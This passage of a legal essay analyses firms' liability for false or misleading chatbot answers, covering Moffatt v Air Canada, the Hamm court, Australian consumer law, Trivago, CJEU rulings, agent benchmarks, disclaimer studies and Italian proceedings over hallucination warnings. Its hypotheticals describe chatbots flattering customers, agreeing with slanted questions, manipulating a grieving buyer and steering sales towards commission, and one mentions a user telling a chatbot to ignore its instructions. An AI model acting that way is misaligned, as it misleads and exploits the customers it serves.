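The paragraph is better read as inferring carelessness from the airline's lack of evidence than as holding that a firm is careless whenever it misstates its own policy. Rivers stated the standard as reasonable care, not accuracy, and the broader reading would make negligence almost the same as liability without fault. On the narrower reading, the customer proved that the chatbot had contradicted the airline's own website, the airline offered no evidence of care, and the tribunal concluded that it had not taken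 reasonable care. Rivers explicitly reasoned this way about the amount of the fare, inferring from the airline's silence that it had no better figure. A firm that produced its test records would then have a real chance of winning.

The kind of chatbot also affects whether the firm can be called careless. The tribunal heard no evidence about Air Canada's chatbot, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Air Canada's spokesperson later said that the airline had developed it before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. If so, a person probably wrote or approved the sentence about 90 days, and it is easy to call that person careless. It is harder to identify a careless person when a language model generates the sentence, because no one wrote or approved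 it.

After reading the spokesperson's statement, Sookman concluded that the ruling offers no insight into liability for AI chatbots. That goes a little too far, because the reasoning on attribution and reliance does not depend on how the software produced the words. But he is right about carelessness, where the case offers very little to a claimant suing over a language model's misstatement.

### What the ruling is worth as precedent

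*Moffatt* has little formal weight as a precedent. In an unrelated dispute about an apartment building, the Civil Resolution Tribunal described its own earlier decisions as "not binding", though it found them persuasive. Another tribunal member could therefore depart from *Moffatt*, and a court certainly could. Rivers also decided the case on written submissions from a claimant without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee. The five-part test binds Canadian courts, but it is older than this technology and does not settle what reasonable care means for a chatbot.

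No later Canadian decision is known to have followed or limited *Moffatt*. Lepore and Sanft (2026), in *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the year from the law firm Lenczner Slaght, still use it as their example of a company being held responsible for a chatbot's output and name no newer one. The 2025 rulings they compare with it concern lawyers who filed case citations invented by AI, which the courts repeatedly condemned. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a lawyer can check every citation before filing it and is careless not to. Checking every chatbot answer before the customer saw it would defeat the purpose of having a chatbot, so a shop's care has to consist of what it does before launch and when errors come to light.

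The case also leaves open the question about consumer statutes, because Moffatt did not plead one and the tribunal did not consider one. Sookman told National Magazine that it remained to be seen whether consumer protection laws would apply when an AI system misled a customer. *Moffatt* is therefore evidence about attribution and negligence, but it is not a ruling on misleading-conduct law, although people often cite it as one.

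### A retailer that tested its chatbot

Suppose a retailer puts 2,000 questions to its chatbot before launch, checks every answer against its policies, and fixes the 4 errors it finds. Months later, the chatbot tells a customer that she can return a coffee machine from the clearance sale. She can't, and she loses $300 on a machine she doesn't want.

Under section 18 she has to show that the answer was misleading and that she lost the $300 because of it. The 2,000 questions do not affect whether the retailer is liable. The Australian Treasury cites the High Court's 2004 decision in *Butcher v Lachlan Elder Realty* for the rule that reasonable care is no defence.

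In a negligence claim, the retailer could accept that it owed her a duty of care, that the answer was false, that she relied on it and that she lost money. It would contest only whether it had been careless, and it has the kind of evidence of care that Air Canada never produced. She would have to prove that a careful retailer would have done more. If nothing in the tests pointed to a problem with clearance goods, she would probably fail and bear the $300 loss herself.

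Her prospects improve as soon as the facts change a little.

| The new error | Section 18 | Negligent misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles none of the 4, on a subject the tests covered well | Retailer pays | Customer probably bears the loss |
| Concerns a subject the tests left out | Retailer pays | Depends on whether a careful retailer would have expected the question |
| Is of the same kind as one of the 4, which the retailer had fixed only for the exact question tested | Retailer pays | Retailer probably pays |
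| Repeats an answer that another customer had already reported | Retailer pays | Retailer almost certainly pays |

The retailer can't say that it expected no more errors. Four wrong answers in 2,000 is a rate of 0.2%, and the test covered only a sample of the questions that customers might ask. If the fixes cured only those 4 answers, the retailer should expect around 20 wrong answers a year at 10,000 questions a year. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%, which would mean between 5 and 50 wrong answers. Even a second test with 2,000 fresh questions and no errors would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%.

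The retailer therefore has to defend its decision to use the chatbot knowing that some answers would be wrong. That decision is often reasonable, since firms also employ people who make mistakes. But it is harder to defend when a cheap precaution was available for the answers that cost customers the most. The retailer could have had someone write a fixed text on returns for the chatbot to show whenever the subject came up. A court might well think that a careful firm would have done so, even with an error rate of 0.2%.

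In Germany, a court can order a firm to stop without finding fault, but damages require it. A customer seeking damages would probably have to meet the foreseeability test in the Hamm court's fallback holding. A court in Hangzhou, China, also made liability depend on fault when it ruled on a false answer from a general-purpose assistant.

### What published tests tell a careful firm

Carelessness depends on what a reasonable firm would have foreseen, and the failure rates of AI customer-service agents are now public. The best-known tests come from Sierra, a company that sells such agents. In these tests, an AI agent converses with a simulated customer, consults a written policy and uses software tools to change bookings or accounts. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in the airline, retail and telecom versions, the agent must either refuse a request the policy forbids or correctly carry out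 one it permits.

Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that the leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks on those tests at the first attempt. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* found that some failures were caused by defects in the test, such as answer keys that required a cancellation the policy prohibited, and kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. The best of 13 agents scored 83.1% on those 26 tasks and the weakest 32.1%, so a firm could be careless just in its choice of model.

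Scores fall sharply when the policy is long. Sierra built a newer test around an imaginary bank with 698 documents on its products and internal procedures. A typical task draws on about 19 of them. In March 2026 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks at the first attempt. When Sierra gave the agents the right documents, the best score was still only about 40%. The agents also misapplied rules they had been given, so a firm would gain less than it might hope from tidying up its documents. Models have improved quickly since. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* gives Qwen3.8 Max the top score on the same test, 51.3%, with two other models just behind.

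The bank test also shows a weakness in the retailer's method. Sierra ran each task four times, and GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks on the first attempt but only 20.6% in all four attempts. A language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly another time. If the retailer asked each of its 2,000 questions only once, it learned less than the number suggests. A careful firm would ask the important questions several times in different words.

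An agent can also reach the right result in a way the law forbids. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks in regulated fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare, and scored separately whether the customer got the right outcome and whether the agent followed the required steps. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction over the phone with a bank that requires written confirmation. Under American rules, the bank must tell her about this requirement and give her the address for sending the confirmation. An agent that files the dispute correctly but omits this information passes on outcome and fails on process.

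The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of runs, but in only 13.8% did they also follow the required steps. The gap was widest in banking, at 94% against 6%. Another language model did part of the grading, and a human expert who reviewed a sample agreed with 95% of its findings of failure. The more important limits are that the seven models tested did not include the newest ones, and that many of the failures were omissions or steps taken in the wrong order, so the 13.8% figure does not measure how often the agents made false statements.

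All of these tasks are much harder than answering a question about returning a coffee machine, so a 50% failure rate on the imaginary bank does not predict how often a shop's chatbot will fail. But the results are public notice to firms that a chatbot handling complicated disputes will often fail. For simple questions, the firm's own tests and complaint records are better evidence of what it should have foreseen.

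The tests also raise the standard of care, because some of them compare designs. *Beyond IVR* (2026) found that a support agent guided step by step through a firm's workflow performed more reliably than one working from a fixed set of instructions. Once a more reliable design is known and affordable, a firm that chooses a less reliable one will find it harder to defend its choice as reasonable.

The customer also has to prove that she relied on the answer reasonably. As chatbots' error rates become better known, it gets easier to prove that the firm should have foreseen the error but harder to prove that she was entitled to believe the answer. Sookman asked in National Magazine whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI's advice "when you know they can be unreliable". I expect most courts to side with the customer when the question concerns the firm's own rules, because the firm put the chatbot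 there to answer such questions. Section 18 does not separately require reasonable reliance.

### The complaint that the rule punishes small firms

If no amount of care eliminates chatbot errors, liability without fault makes firms pay for some errors they could not have prevented. Businesses and others raised a version of this objection in the Australian Treasury's review of consumer law. They argued that because AI systems tend to hallucinate, a rule without a fault element might discourage firms, especially small ones, from adopting them. Some also worried that small or less sophisticated businesses would inadvertently mislead customers through off-the-shelf systems.

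The review's final report of October 2025 rejected the argument. It called the prohibition, which applies regardless of intention, fundamental to Australian consumer protection, and found that hallucination "does not warrant a re-examination" of it. It reasoned that many businesses already have to assess whether their systems might mislead customers, and that they are responsible for making sure their technology is fit for purpose. It conceded that this assessment may be particularly difficult for smaller firms, but said they may be able to recover from the chatbot's supplier if the fault breached the supplier's own obligations to them as customers.

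The objectors are right about the technology, but neither side offered figures on whether the rule keeps small firms from using chatbots. The Treasury's reply also relies mostly on the rule's age and importance, which would not persuade anyone who thinks chatbots have changed the situation.

A better defence of the rule is that someone must bear the $300 loss whatever the law says, and a fault requirement would only move it from the retailer to the customer. The retailer chose to use a chatbot, saves money by it and can spread the cost of errors over all its sales. In the example, 20 wrong answers a year would cost $6,000 if each led to a $300 loss, but most would lead to none. If customers' losses exceed what the chatbot saves the retailer, the rule is right to discourage its use.

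Firms already bear the same burden for their human staff. When a shop assistant honestly misremembers the returns policy, section 18 makes the shop liable however well it trained her. If hallucinations were exempt, the shop could escape liability for the same mistake by replacing her with a chatbot.

The objection is stronger against the penalties available under section 29, which also apply without proof of fault. The retailer's testing should at least count in its favour when the court sets the amount, but a small firm that has never been through such a case can't be sure how much the testing will help.

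The case for requiring carelessness is stronger where a single error reaches many people. A shop assistant who has a rule wrong misleads customers one at a time, and a colleague may overhear her. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks over a weekend, and a small shop might then owe hundreds of refunds for an error it discovered on Monday. But requiring carelessness would spare the shop by leaving hundreds of customers out of pocket, none of whom could have read the chatbot's logs.

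## What makes a chatbot's answer misleading

When a firm is responsible for its chatbot's statements whether or not it was careless, it still breaks misleading-conduct law only if those statements mislead. Courts judge this by the impression an answer leaves on a reasonable customer. The firm's intentions don't matter, and even a true answer can mislead.

### The impression on a reasonable customer

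In the case of the two beauty doctors, the Hamm court applied the standard German test, under which a statement is misleading if the understanding it creates in its audience does not match the facts. In the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the judges took the standpoint of a reasonably informed and attentive consumer who might become a patient. They needed no survey because they belonged to that audience. They held that patients would take all three of the chatbot's titles, including the two invented ones, to mean that the doctors had completed specialist training in plastic surgery.

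Australian courts use a two-step test, which the Federal Court of Australia set out in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020). The court first decides what message the conduct conveyed, then whether that message was likely to lead ordinary or reasonable members of the audience into error. Confusing them is not enough, and the court disregards extreme or fanciful reactions. A claimant can prove a breach without showing that anyone was deceived.

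Not every false statement is misleading. If a chatbot calls a sofa the comfiest in the galaxy, no reasonable customer believes it, and Consumer Affairs Victoria classes such talk as harmless "puffery". Under EU law, a false statement must also be likely to change a transactional decision to count as misleading, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013). A chatbot that misstates the year a sofa was designed will rarely change anyone's mind about buying it.

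### A plain factual error

A customer's dishwasher breaks down after 14 months. She asks the retailer's chatbot what she can do, and it replies that the warranty lasted 12 months, so she has no claim. The retailer's own warranty did last 12 months, but the law gives buyers of faulty goods rights that do not end when that warranty expires.

Both legal systems easily cover this answer. In Australia, it falls under section 29, so the retailer risks a penalty. *Chatbots on the front line*, by the law firm Lander & Rogers, names refunds and returns as one of the biggest risks for firms with chatbots, because the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has already sought large penalties from businesses that misstated customers' rights in this area. The European directive also covers the answer, because it may lead the customer to drop a valid claim.

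The closest European precedent involves a human error. In the CJEU's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a Hungarian cable subscriber wanted to cancel on the last day he had paid for and asked the company when that was. The company told him 10 February 2011, but the right date was 10 January. He cancelled for February, and the company billed him 5,243 forints (roughly €20) for the extra weeks. The consumer authority fined the company 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court set the fine aside, reasoning that someone had mistyped one digit, that the mistake affected one customer, and that he could have found the right date elsewhere.

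The CJEU held that a single wrong answer to a single consumer is a misleading practice, whether or not the company meant it and however small the loss. The court also found it irrelevant that the consumer, Mr Szabó, could have checked the answer, because the directive assumes that consumers know less than traders. National authorities may consider the frequency of the error, the company's intentions and the harm when they set the penalty. A chatbot's one-off hallucination about a customer's own contract is hard to distinguish from this case.

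Australian law is similarly strict. In a 2013 case about broadband advertising, the High Court held that a firm can mislead people by drawing them into "the marketing web" with a false belief, even if they learn the truth before they buy. Showing the correct returns policy at the checkout therefore doesn't necessarily stop a chatbot's earlier misstatement from being misleading, though it may prevent any loss.

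### A true answer that leaves something out

A customer asks a gym's chatbot whether she can cancel her membership at any time. It answers that she can, from her account page. This is true, but the gym charges three months' fees to anyone who leaves in the first year.

If a gym's chatbot leaves out the charge when a customer asks about cancelling, Australian courts would consider whether she could reasonably expect the gym to mention it. Courts judge this objectively and case by case, as the Australian Treasury explains. A business need not disclose everything useful to a customer, or disregard its own interests. But someone who asks about cancelling plainly wants to know what it costs, so the gym's answer would probably mislead her.

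According to the Treasury, nobody can reasonably expect a firm to disclose information that it doesn't know. This limit is awkward to apply to chatbots. Suppose the search program failed to retrieve the clause on the leaving fee, so the model never received it. The better view is that the gym's knowledge counts, since the gym wrote the clause and the answer is the gym's own. If the gym could rely on the chatbot not "knowing" about the fee, a firm with a worse search program would have a better defence.

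The Treasury's example of the appliance chatbot does not help the gym. That chatbot had no data on rivals' prices, which are outside the retailer's business, whereas the leaving fee is in the gym's own contract.

The outcome of that example depended on whether the retailer had let customers expect a comparison across all shops. A retailer can create that expectation through the chatbot's name, its greeting or an advertisement, and the chatbot can also create it during a conversation. If a customer asks whether she is getting the best price around and the chatbot says yes, the retailer can hardly argue afterwards that the chatbot covered only the shop's own products.

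A separate article of the European directive prohibits omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The gym's answer would probably breach that article, and it might also count as a misleading action, since correct information can deceive by its overall presentation. The Italian competition authority applied the omission rules to an online service when it fined the railway company Trenitalia €5 million. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice criticises Italian legislation governing unfair commercial practices*, Trenitalia's online offers consisted mainly of high-speed train journeys and left out much cheaper regional trains. Trenitalia has contested the fine, so the case shows only the regulator's reading of the rule, not yet the courts'. A chatbot that offers a single journey could leave out cheaper ones even more easily.

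### A recommendation that favours the seller

A customer asks a retailer's chatbot which of its espresso machines would suit a beginner who drinks one cup a day. The chatbot describes an expensive model accurately and calls it the best match for her, but does not tell her that the retailer has instructed it to favour brands that pay commission.

The ACCC's case against Trivago, the hotel-comparison site, shows that a court can find a ranking misleading even if every price in it is correct. For each hotel, the site displayed offers from several booking sites and highlighted one in large green type above a "View Deal" button. An algorithm chose the green offer by scoring each offer on its price, how that price compared with competing prices, how often users clicked, and the fee the booking site would pay Trivago for each click. Trivago did not show offers whose fee was below a minimum.

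Experts for both sides agreed that the green offer was more expensive than an available alternative in 66.8% of listings. Trivago's own expert ranked the fee as the second most important factor, after price, with a weight between 33.8% and 44.8%.

The judge held that the layout itself conveyed that the green offer was the cheapest or had some other feature that made it more attractive. This was untrue in many listings, because the offer was not the cheapest and the algorithm did not consider the room's other features. Trivago had added explanations that appeared when a user hovered over certain parts of the page, but the judge found them too opaque to change that impression.

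Trivago appealed, arguing in part that consumers took the green offer as Trivago's opinion, and lost. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges called this argument "entirely unfounded". They reasoned that users know no human chooses the results and therefore expect an objective assessment that matches their search. This reasoning carries over well to chatbots, because a firm cannot easily present a recommendation as someone's personal view when customers know that no person made it.

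Two years later, in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. Trivago had proposed at most A$15 million and the ACCC at least A$90 million. The court also barred Trivago for five years from repeating the claim about its green offers. The conduct had lasted nearly three years, and users had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest. The court estimated that they had overpaid by about A$30 million, according to New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022). The penalty was less than the roughly A$58 million in fees that Trivago admitted receiving for clicks on more expensive offers, according to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*.

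The espresso case is stronger than *Trivago* in one respect, because the chatbot said in words what Trivago only implied by its layout. It is weaker in two others. Trivago presented itself as an impartial comparison service, whereas customers expect a shop to promote its own stock. And a court can check which hotel offer is the cheapest, but it has no comparable test for which machine is best for a beginner. The regulator would have to show that "best match for you" conveyed a choice based on the customer's needs, and that commission had influenced the choice. The retailer's instruction to the chatbot would be strong evidence of this. Without such an instruction, the regulator would have a harder task than the ACCC, because a language model contains no figure for the weight given to commission. In *Trivago*, the ACCC's expert could estimate the weight of the fee by studying the algorithm.

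Some respondents to the Australian Treasury's review thought misleading conduct was easier to establish where there is a misrepresentation or factual error than where there is an omission or an "evaluative error". The review defines an evaluative error as an error of judgement caused by conduct that influences how people decide or their basic attitude to a brand. A court can compare a customer's belief about a price with the real price, but it has nothing definite to compare with her inflated opinion of a brand. Treasury conceded that consumers may find it hard to prove that an AI misled them by omission, but considered the burden of proof fair. It did not separately address evaluative errors.

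Consumer Affairs Victoria advises that an opinion can mislead if the person giving it had no reasonable grounds for it. A retailer that never told its chatbot which machines suit beginners would struggle to name any grounds for the chatbot's recommendation to a beginner.

The EU directive lists fitness for purpose among the product features a firm can mislead customers about, so recommending an unsuitable machine can be misleading. Since 2022, EU law has also required firms that show search results in reply to a consumer's query to clearly disclose any payment for a higher ranking. It is uncertain whether a single recommendation from a chatbot counts as a search result. If it does, the regulator would not need to prove any effect on the customer's judgement.

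### Persuasion without a false fact

A customer tells a mattress shop's chatbot that she has barely slept since her separation. It replies that she has been through a lot this year and deserves some rest, and offers to deliver the Deluxe model by Thursday. The Deluxe is a good mattress and arrives on Thursday, but she has paid twice what she planned.

Section 18 probably doesn't apply, because the chatbot has not led her to believe anything untrue. It might apply if the chatbot had hinted that the mattress would cure her insomnia. Australian law separately forbids unconscionable conduct, and in October 2024 the government announced a ban on unfair trading practices that would cover manipulative online practices. Neither depends on a false belief, so both suit this case better than section 18.

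European law goes further because the directive prohibits aggressive practices and other unfair practices that distort the average consumer's behaviour, as well as misleading ones. A 2024 ruling about an Italian bank, Compass Banca, determines how far it goes. When borrowers signed for a loan, the bank offered them insurance against risks unrelated to it. The Italian competition authority concluded that this framing made people think the loan and the insurance came as a package, and fined the bank €4.7 million. An Italian court then asked the CJEU whether the law should still treat the average consumer as a rational decision-maker, given what psychologists know about people's biases.

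Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, explain that the CJEU kept the average consumer benchmark but made clear that this consumer is not perfectly rational. National courts may therefore take cognitive biases into account. But the risk of a bias is not enough. It must be "duly established" that the practice materially distorted the average consumer's behaviour in the specific situation, a threshold Hinrichs and De Hert consider rather high.

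For the mattress shop, the most convincing evidence would be a comparison between conversations in which the chatbot brought up customers' personal troubles and conversations in which it did not. If customers in the first group spent much more on similar requests, a court would have some evidence that mentioning their troubles influenced their spending. Only the shop is likely to hold those records, so a customer could rarely prove her case alone.

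According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the European Commission's review concluded that EU consumer law is not clear or effective enough on commercial personalisation. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021), in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, had already found significant legal barriers to tackling the exploitation of consumers' vulnerabilities. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC wants the burden of proof adjusted and the definition of the average consumer to reflect everyone's potential vulnerability online. But the think tank CERRE, in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), sees no need to fundamentally revise the average-consumer benchmark. The CJEU already allows courts to consider biases, so a new definition would probably change less than an easier burden of proof.

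### The average consumer of a private conversation

A court can judge an advertisement by imagining a typical member of its audience, but only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that answer may depend on everything she has typed before. The Hungarian cable case settled that misleading one customer is enough for a breach, but a court still has to decide whose understanding of the conversation to judge it by.

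The natural solution under the directive is to imagine the average consumer reading the same exchange from the beginning in the customer's place. If the customer has said she is buying for a child with asthma, the average consumer reads the answer about the fabric with that in mind, but the customer's own credulity is irrelevant.

Australian courts look more closely at the individual when a firm deals with particular people. In *Butcher*, the 2004 case about an estate agent's brochure, the High Court considered what the agent and the buyers knew about each other. The same approach could help a customer who has told a chatbot that she reads English poorly, since the transcript records that the firm had this information, but it could hurt a customer who has revealed that she knows the returns policy well.

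A regulator suing over thousands of conversations doesn't have to count how many customers believed the answers. The appeal judges in *Trivago* agreed with an earlier ruling that section 18 does not require a significant number of people to be misled, and that attempts to estimate such a number are almost always illusory. The regulator must, however, identify a common message. Trivago showed everyone much the same layout, yet the judge still had to examine four versions of the website in turn. A chatbot rewords its answer each time, so it may tell one customer that she has 60 days, another that she usually has 60 days, and a third that she should check the terms. The regulator could group the conversations by the question asked and the rule stated, and would probably have to leave out the more cautious answers.

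### Leading and trick questions

The Hamm court did not have to decide whether a firm is liable for false answers that a user provokes with a slanted question, since the questions about the two doctors were neutral. Chatbots tend to agree with users, so firms are likely to argue that they are not liable for such answers.

Under the impression test, a firm should probably not be excused just because the customer's question showed which answer she hoped for. When the sofa customer writes "I can return it, right?" and the chatbot agrees, she is left with the same false belief as if she had asked neutrally. Customers often phrase questions this way. A shop assistant who said yes to please her would also mislead her.

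A chatbot's answer is also misleading when it accepts a customer's own mistake. Suppose she writes that the shop gives 60 days for returns and asks when her 60 days end. If the chatbot calculates a date, it confirms a rule that does not exist. In Australia, the test for when silence is misleading leads to the same result, because a customer can reasonably expect a shop to correct her when she misstates its terms.

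If a user tells a chatbot to ignore its instructions and confirm that he has a lifetime right of return, then sends the shop a screenshot of the answer, his claim should fail under both systems. The chatbot's statement is false, but he knows that no such right exists, so it has not misled him, and a reasonable person who had typed the same prompt would not believe it either.

Test questions from consumer associations and regulators fall between these cases. The tester usually suspects the truth and is not deceived, but the answer can still be misleading if it was likely to mislead a customer. The deciding factor should be whether a genuine customer might plausibly have asked the same thing. A competitor that tries 500 loaded phrasings until one produces a false answer has shown very little about what customers are told. Under the reasoning in the Hungarian case, a single plausible exchange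 could still prove a breach, but a court could consider how rare the error was when it sets the penalty.

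## Whether a warning that AI makes mistakes protects the firm

When a customer complains about a chatbot's false answer on returns, the shop will often point to a line under the chat window, such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." That line could matter legally in three separate ways, and may be effective in one but not the others. It could change what a reasonable customer takes the answer to mean, so that the answer is no longer misleading. It could show that the shop took care, which helps only where liability depends on fault. Or it could be information that consumer law requires the firm to give, in which case omitting it may be unlawful even if nobody has complained of a false answer.

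### What consumers supposedly know already

Aesthetify, whose chatbot invented specialist titles for two doctors, argued that the public knows AI-generated answers are prone to error and would in any case look at the doctors' profiles on the website, which were correct. On that view, the false titles could not have influenced anyone's choice of clinic, and German law forbids a misleading statement only if it could have such an influence. The firm does not appear to have relied on a printed warning, which this argument would have made unnecessary.

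The Hamm court rejected the argument. It held that Aesthetify had not identified any general rule of experience that consumers treat chatbot answers as unreliable until they have checked them, and that no such rule exists. The judges thought a large share of consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they see machines as less prone to error than people. The court added that if customers really distrusted the answers, Aesthetify would surely not have chosen a chatbot to communicate with them.

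That last remark is weaker than it seems, since a firm may install a chatbot because it is cheap, whether or not customers fully believe it. The judges also cited no research on how people regard machines. But it was the company that claimed general knowledge about AI cancels the effect of a specific false statement, and it offered nothing to support this.

A printed warning might do better than common knowledge, because the customer sees it while she is reading the answer.

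### What people do when they see a warning

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging for firms. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on AI answers that may be false, and distinguishes between becoming sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. General warnings that errors are possible are among the easiest measures for a firm to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed. In one of the trials, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), medical students solved diagnostic problems with ChatGPT. Students who saw the standard warning took ChatGPT's advice no differently from students who saw none.

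Another experiment in the review, with 400 participants, tested a persistent disclaimer and two other measures. Each reduced excessive reliance in at least some set-ups, but people generally got no better at relying on the AI only when it was right. This matters legally because a warning that makes customers slightly more doubtful of every answer, true or false, does not correct the false ones.

The largest recent test, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), concerned flattery, not factual error. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some participants saw a permanent banner above the chat. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. One warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered their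 trust in it and their view of its objectivity by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. It did not reliably change how right they felt or whether they meant to make amends.

The result may not carry over to shops, because people care more about being in the right than about a returns period. Ibrahim and colleagues also leave open whether "may make mistakes" notices are similarly limited. Their result still suggests that a firm that asks customers whether its notice made them more careful will learn something about their opinion of the chatbot, but perhaps nothing about what they did next.

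*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a much weaker study, shows the same problem. It surveyed 52 people, most of them highly educated, and found that the placement of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them. Some took the warning as a sign of honesty and trusted the AI more. The author is a school student and the sample is tiny. Respondents who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.26 for those who saw a banner at the top, so the survey question can hardly have measured influence.

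Other evidence suggests that warnings can help. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), participants answered questions using AI output that contained varying numbers of false statements. When there were many, they got 56% right without a warning, 69% with a standard warning and 81% with a warning tailored to the output. When there were few, the figures were 64%, 81% and 89%. Standard warnings can therefore help people whose task is to get the answer right, although nearly a third of their answers were still wrong when the output contained many false statements. But Blanchard and colleagues point out that people who use an organisation's chatbot are usually trying to get something done, not to judge whether each statement is true.

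They also say direct studies of such chatbots in real use remain rare, so the Hamm court's view that many people trust machines more than humans is still partly conjecture. The court needed only the narrower claim that telling people AI makes mistakes does not reliably stop them from acting on a particular false answer, and the experiments support that claim.

A firm could reply that the law's average consumer is reasonably observant and circumspect, whatever participants in experiments do. That is a fair point, because courts apply a legal standard and could assume that this consumer reads a warning directly under the chat box. They would still have to decide what the consumer should conclude from it.

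### A warning as evidence of care

In a claim that depends on fault, the firm can use the warning differently. The law firm Cassels considers Air Canada's failure to disclaim the accuracy of its chatbot, or to stress that its written policies took precedence, a key factor in the *Moffatt* ruling. This reads a lot into the decision, because the tribunal's short passage on carelessness doesn't mention a missing disclaimer. Still, a notice that the written policy prevails would have given the airline at least a partial explanation of why customers should have trusted the policy page over the chatbot.

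A warning is weak evidence that the firm took care, because it does not reduce the number of false answers. Blanchard and colleagues contrast warnings with measures that act before the user sees an answer, such as tying answers to verified documents or having a person review them. A court that asks what the firm did about errors will give more credit to those measures. However, a court in Hangzhou did give weight to notices when it considered whether the developer of a general-purpose assistant had been careless.

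The warning can also count against the firm, because it proves the firm expected mistakes. Aesthetify could hardly have argued that the false answers were unforeseeable with "AI can make mistakes" printed under its chat window.

In a claim for negligent misrepresentation, the warning helps the firm most on reliance. The customer has to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer, which is harder if she saw the warning and ignored it. Section 18 has no such requirement, so there the warning matters mainly for its effect on the overall impression.

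### Italy's proceedings over missing warnings

Italy's competition authority has treated the warning as something firms owe consumers. In 2025 it opened proceedings against the operators of three general-purpose assistants, which are chatbots offered as products in themselves to answer questions on any subject. The operators were the Chinese company DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and the Turkish company ScaleUp, whose app NOVA AI gives access to several other companies' chatbots. The authority objected that the companies had not told users clearly enough that the chatbots could give false answers. None of the cases was about a particular false answer.

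DeepSeek displayed the notice "AI-generated, for reference only" beneath its chat box, but in English even when users typed in Italian. According to *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, the authority found that DeepSeek's terms of use mentioned possible errors, but the terms were only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link. The homepage, registration page and login page contained no warning. NOVA AI gave no warning at all.

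To apply the Italian Consumer Code to the omission, the authority had to connect it to a transactional decision, even though these chatbots are free or have free versions. The authority reasoned that choosing one chatbot over its competitors is such a decision. AGCOM's *Delibera 307/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution of Italy's communications regulator, quotes the authority's reasoning about Mistral, that without adequate information users would choose a chatbot in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on its results. AGCOM's *Delibera 80/26/CONS* (2026) quotes the authority's reasoning about NOVA AI, which adds that the choice is a transactional decision even when the user pays no money.

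According to BDK Advokati, the competition authority cited Italian court rulings that consumer protection covers free goods and services. It considered both the choice of chatbot and the decisions people then make about their health, finances or legal affairs when they believe its answers are reliable. These later decisions are easier to accept as transactional, since dropping an insurance claim on a chatbot's advice plainly qualifies, while opening a free chatbot to ask for a recipe does so only in a rather technical sense.

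DeepSeek said that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations, that it was constantly improving its training data, and that its notices were already sufficient (AGCM 2025, decision of 16 December). Mistral argued that it is common knowledge that AI systems hallucinate, and that its help centre had a whole page on the subject. It also disputed that Italian consumer law applied before 29 May 2025, when it began actively promoting its assistant, Le Chat, in Italy (AGCM 2026, decision of 17 February). The competition authority never ruled on these arguments because all three companies offered commitments.

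DeepSeek's were the most extensive.

- A permanent notice in Italian under the chat box, telling users to "always" check the accuracy of answers, which may contain inaccuracies. The same warning stands on the registration page, before the button that creates an account.
- A further notice at the end of answers on sensitive subjects, such as medicine, law and finance.
- A full Italian translation of the terms of use, with links from the registration page and the permanent notice.
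- Technical work to reduce hallucinations, and training in Italian consumer law for the staff concerned.

The commitments document, DeepSeek (2025), groups the technical measures by phase. Before training, DeepSeek filters low-quality text out of the data. During later training, it uses question-and-answer pairs aimed at hallucinations and penalises invented answers with a reward model, a program that scores the model's answers. Once in use, the assistant can search the web for current information and prioritises authoritative sources. The document describes several of these measures as already in place, so it is hard to tell how much of what DeepSeek promised is new. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site, notes that DeepSeek must report that it has carried out the measures but need not show that its error rate has fallen.

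Mistral committed to displaying a permanent notice that Le Chat can make errors and that users should check its answers, with a shorter version in the app. Under its revised terms, users should not treat the output as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. Mistral had carried out nearly all its commitments before the decision, apart from translating its whole website. NOVA AI also agreed to display an Italian warning and explain that it is a single point of access to other companies' chatbots and does not combine or process their answers. That case closed on 21 April 2026.

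In each case the authority made the commitments binding and closed the proceedings without finding an infringement. A company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of between €10,000 and €10 million, and the authority can suspend its business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) announced all three results on 30 April 2026.

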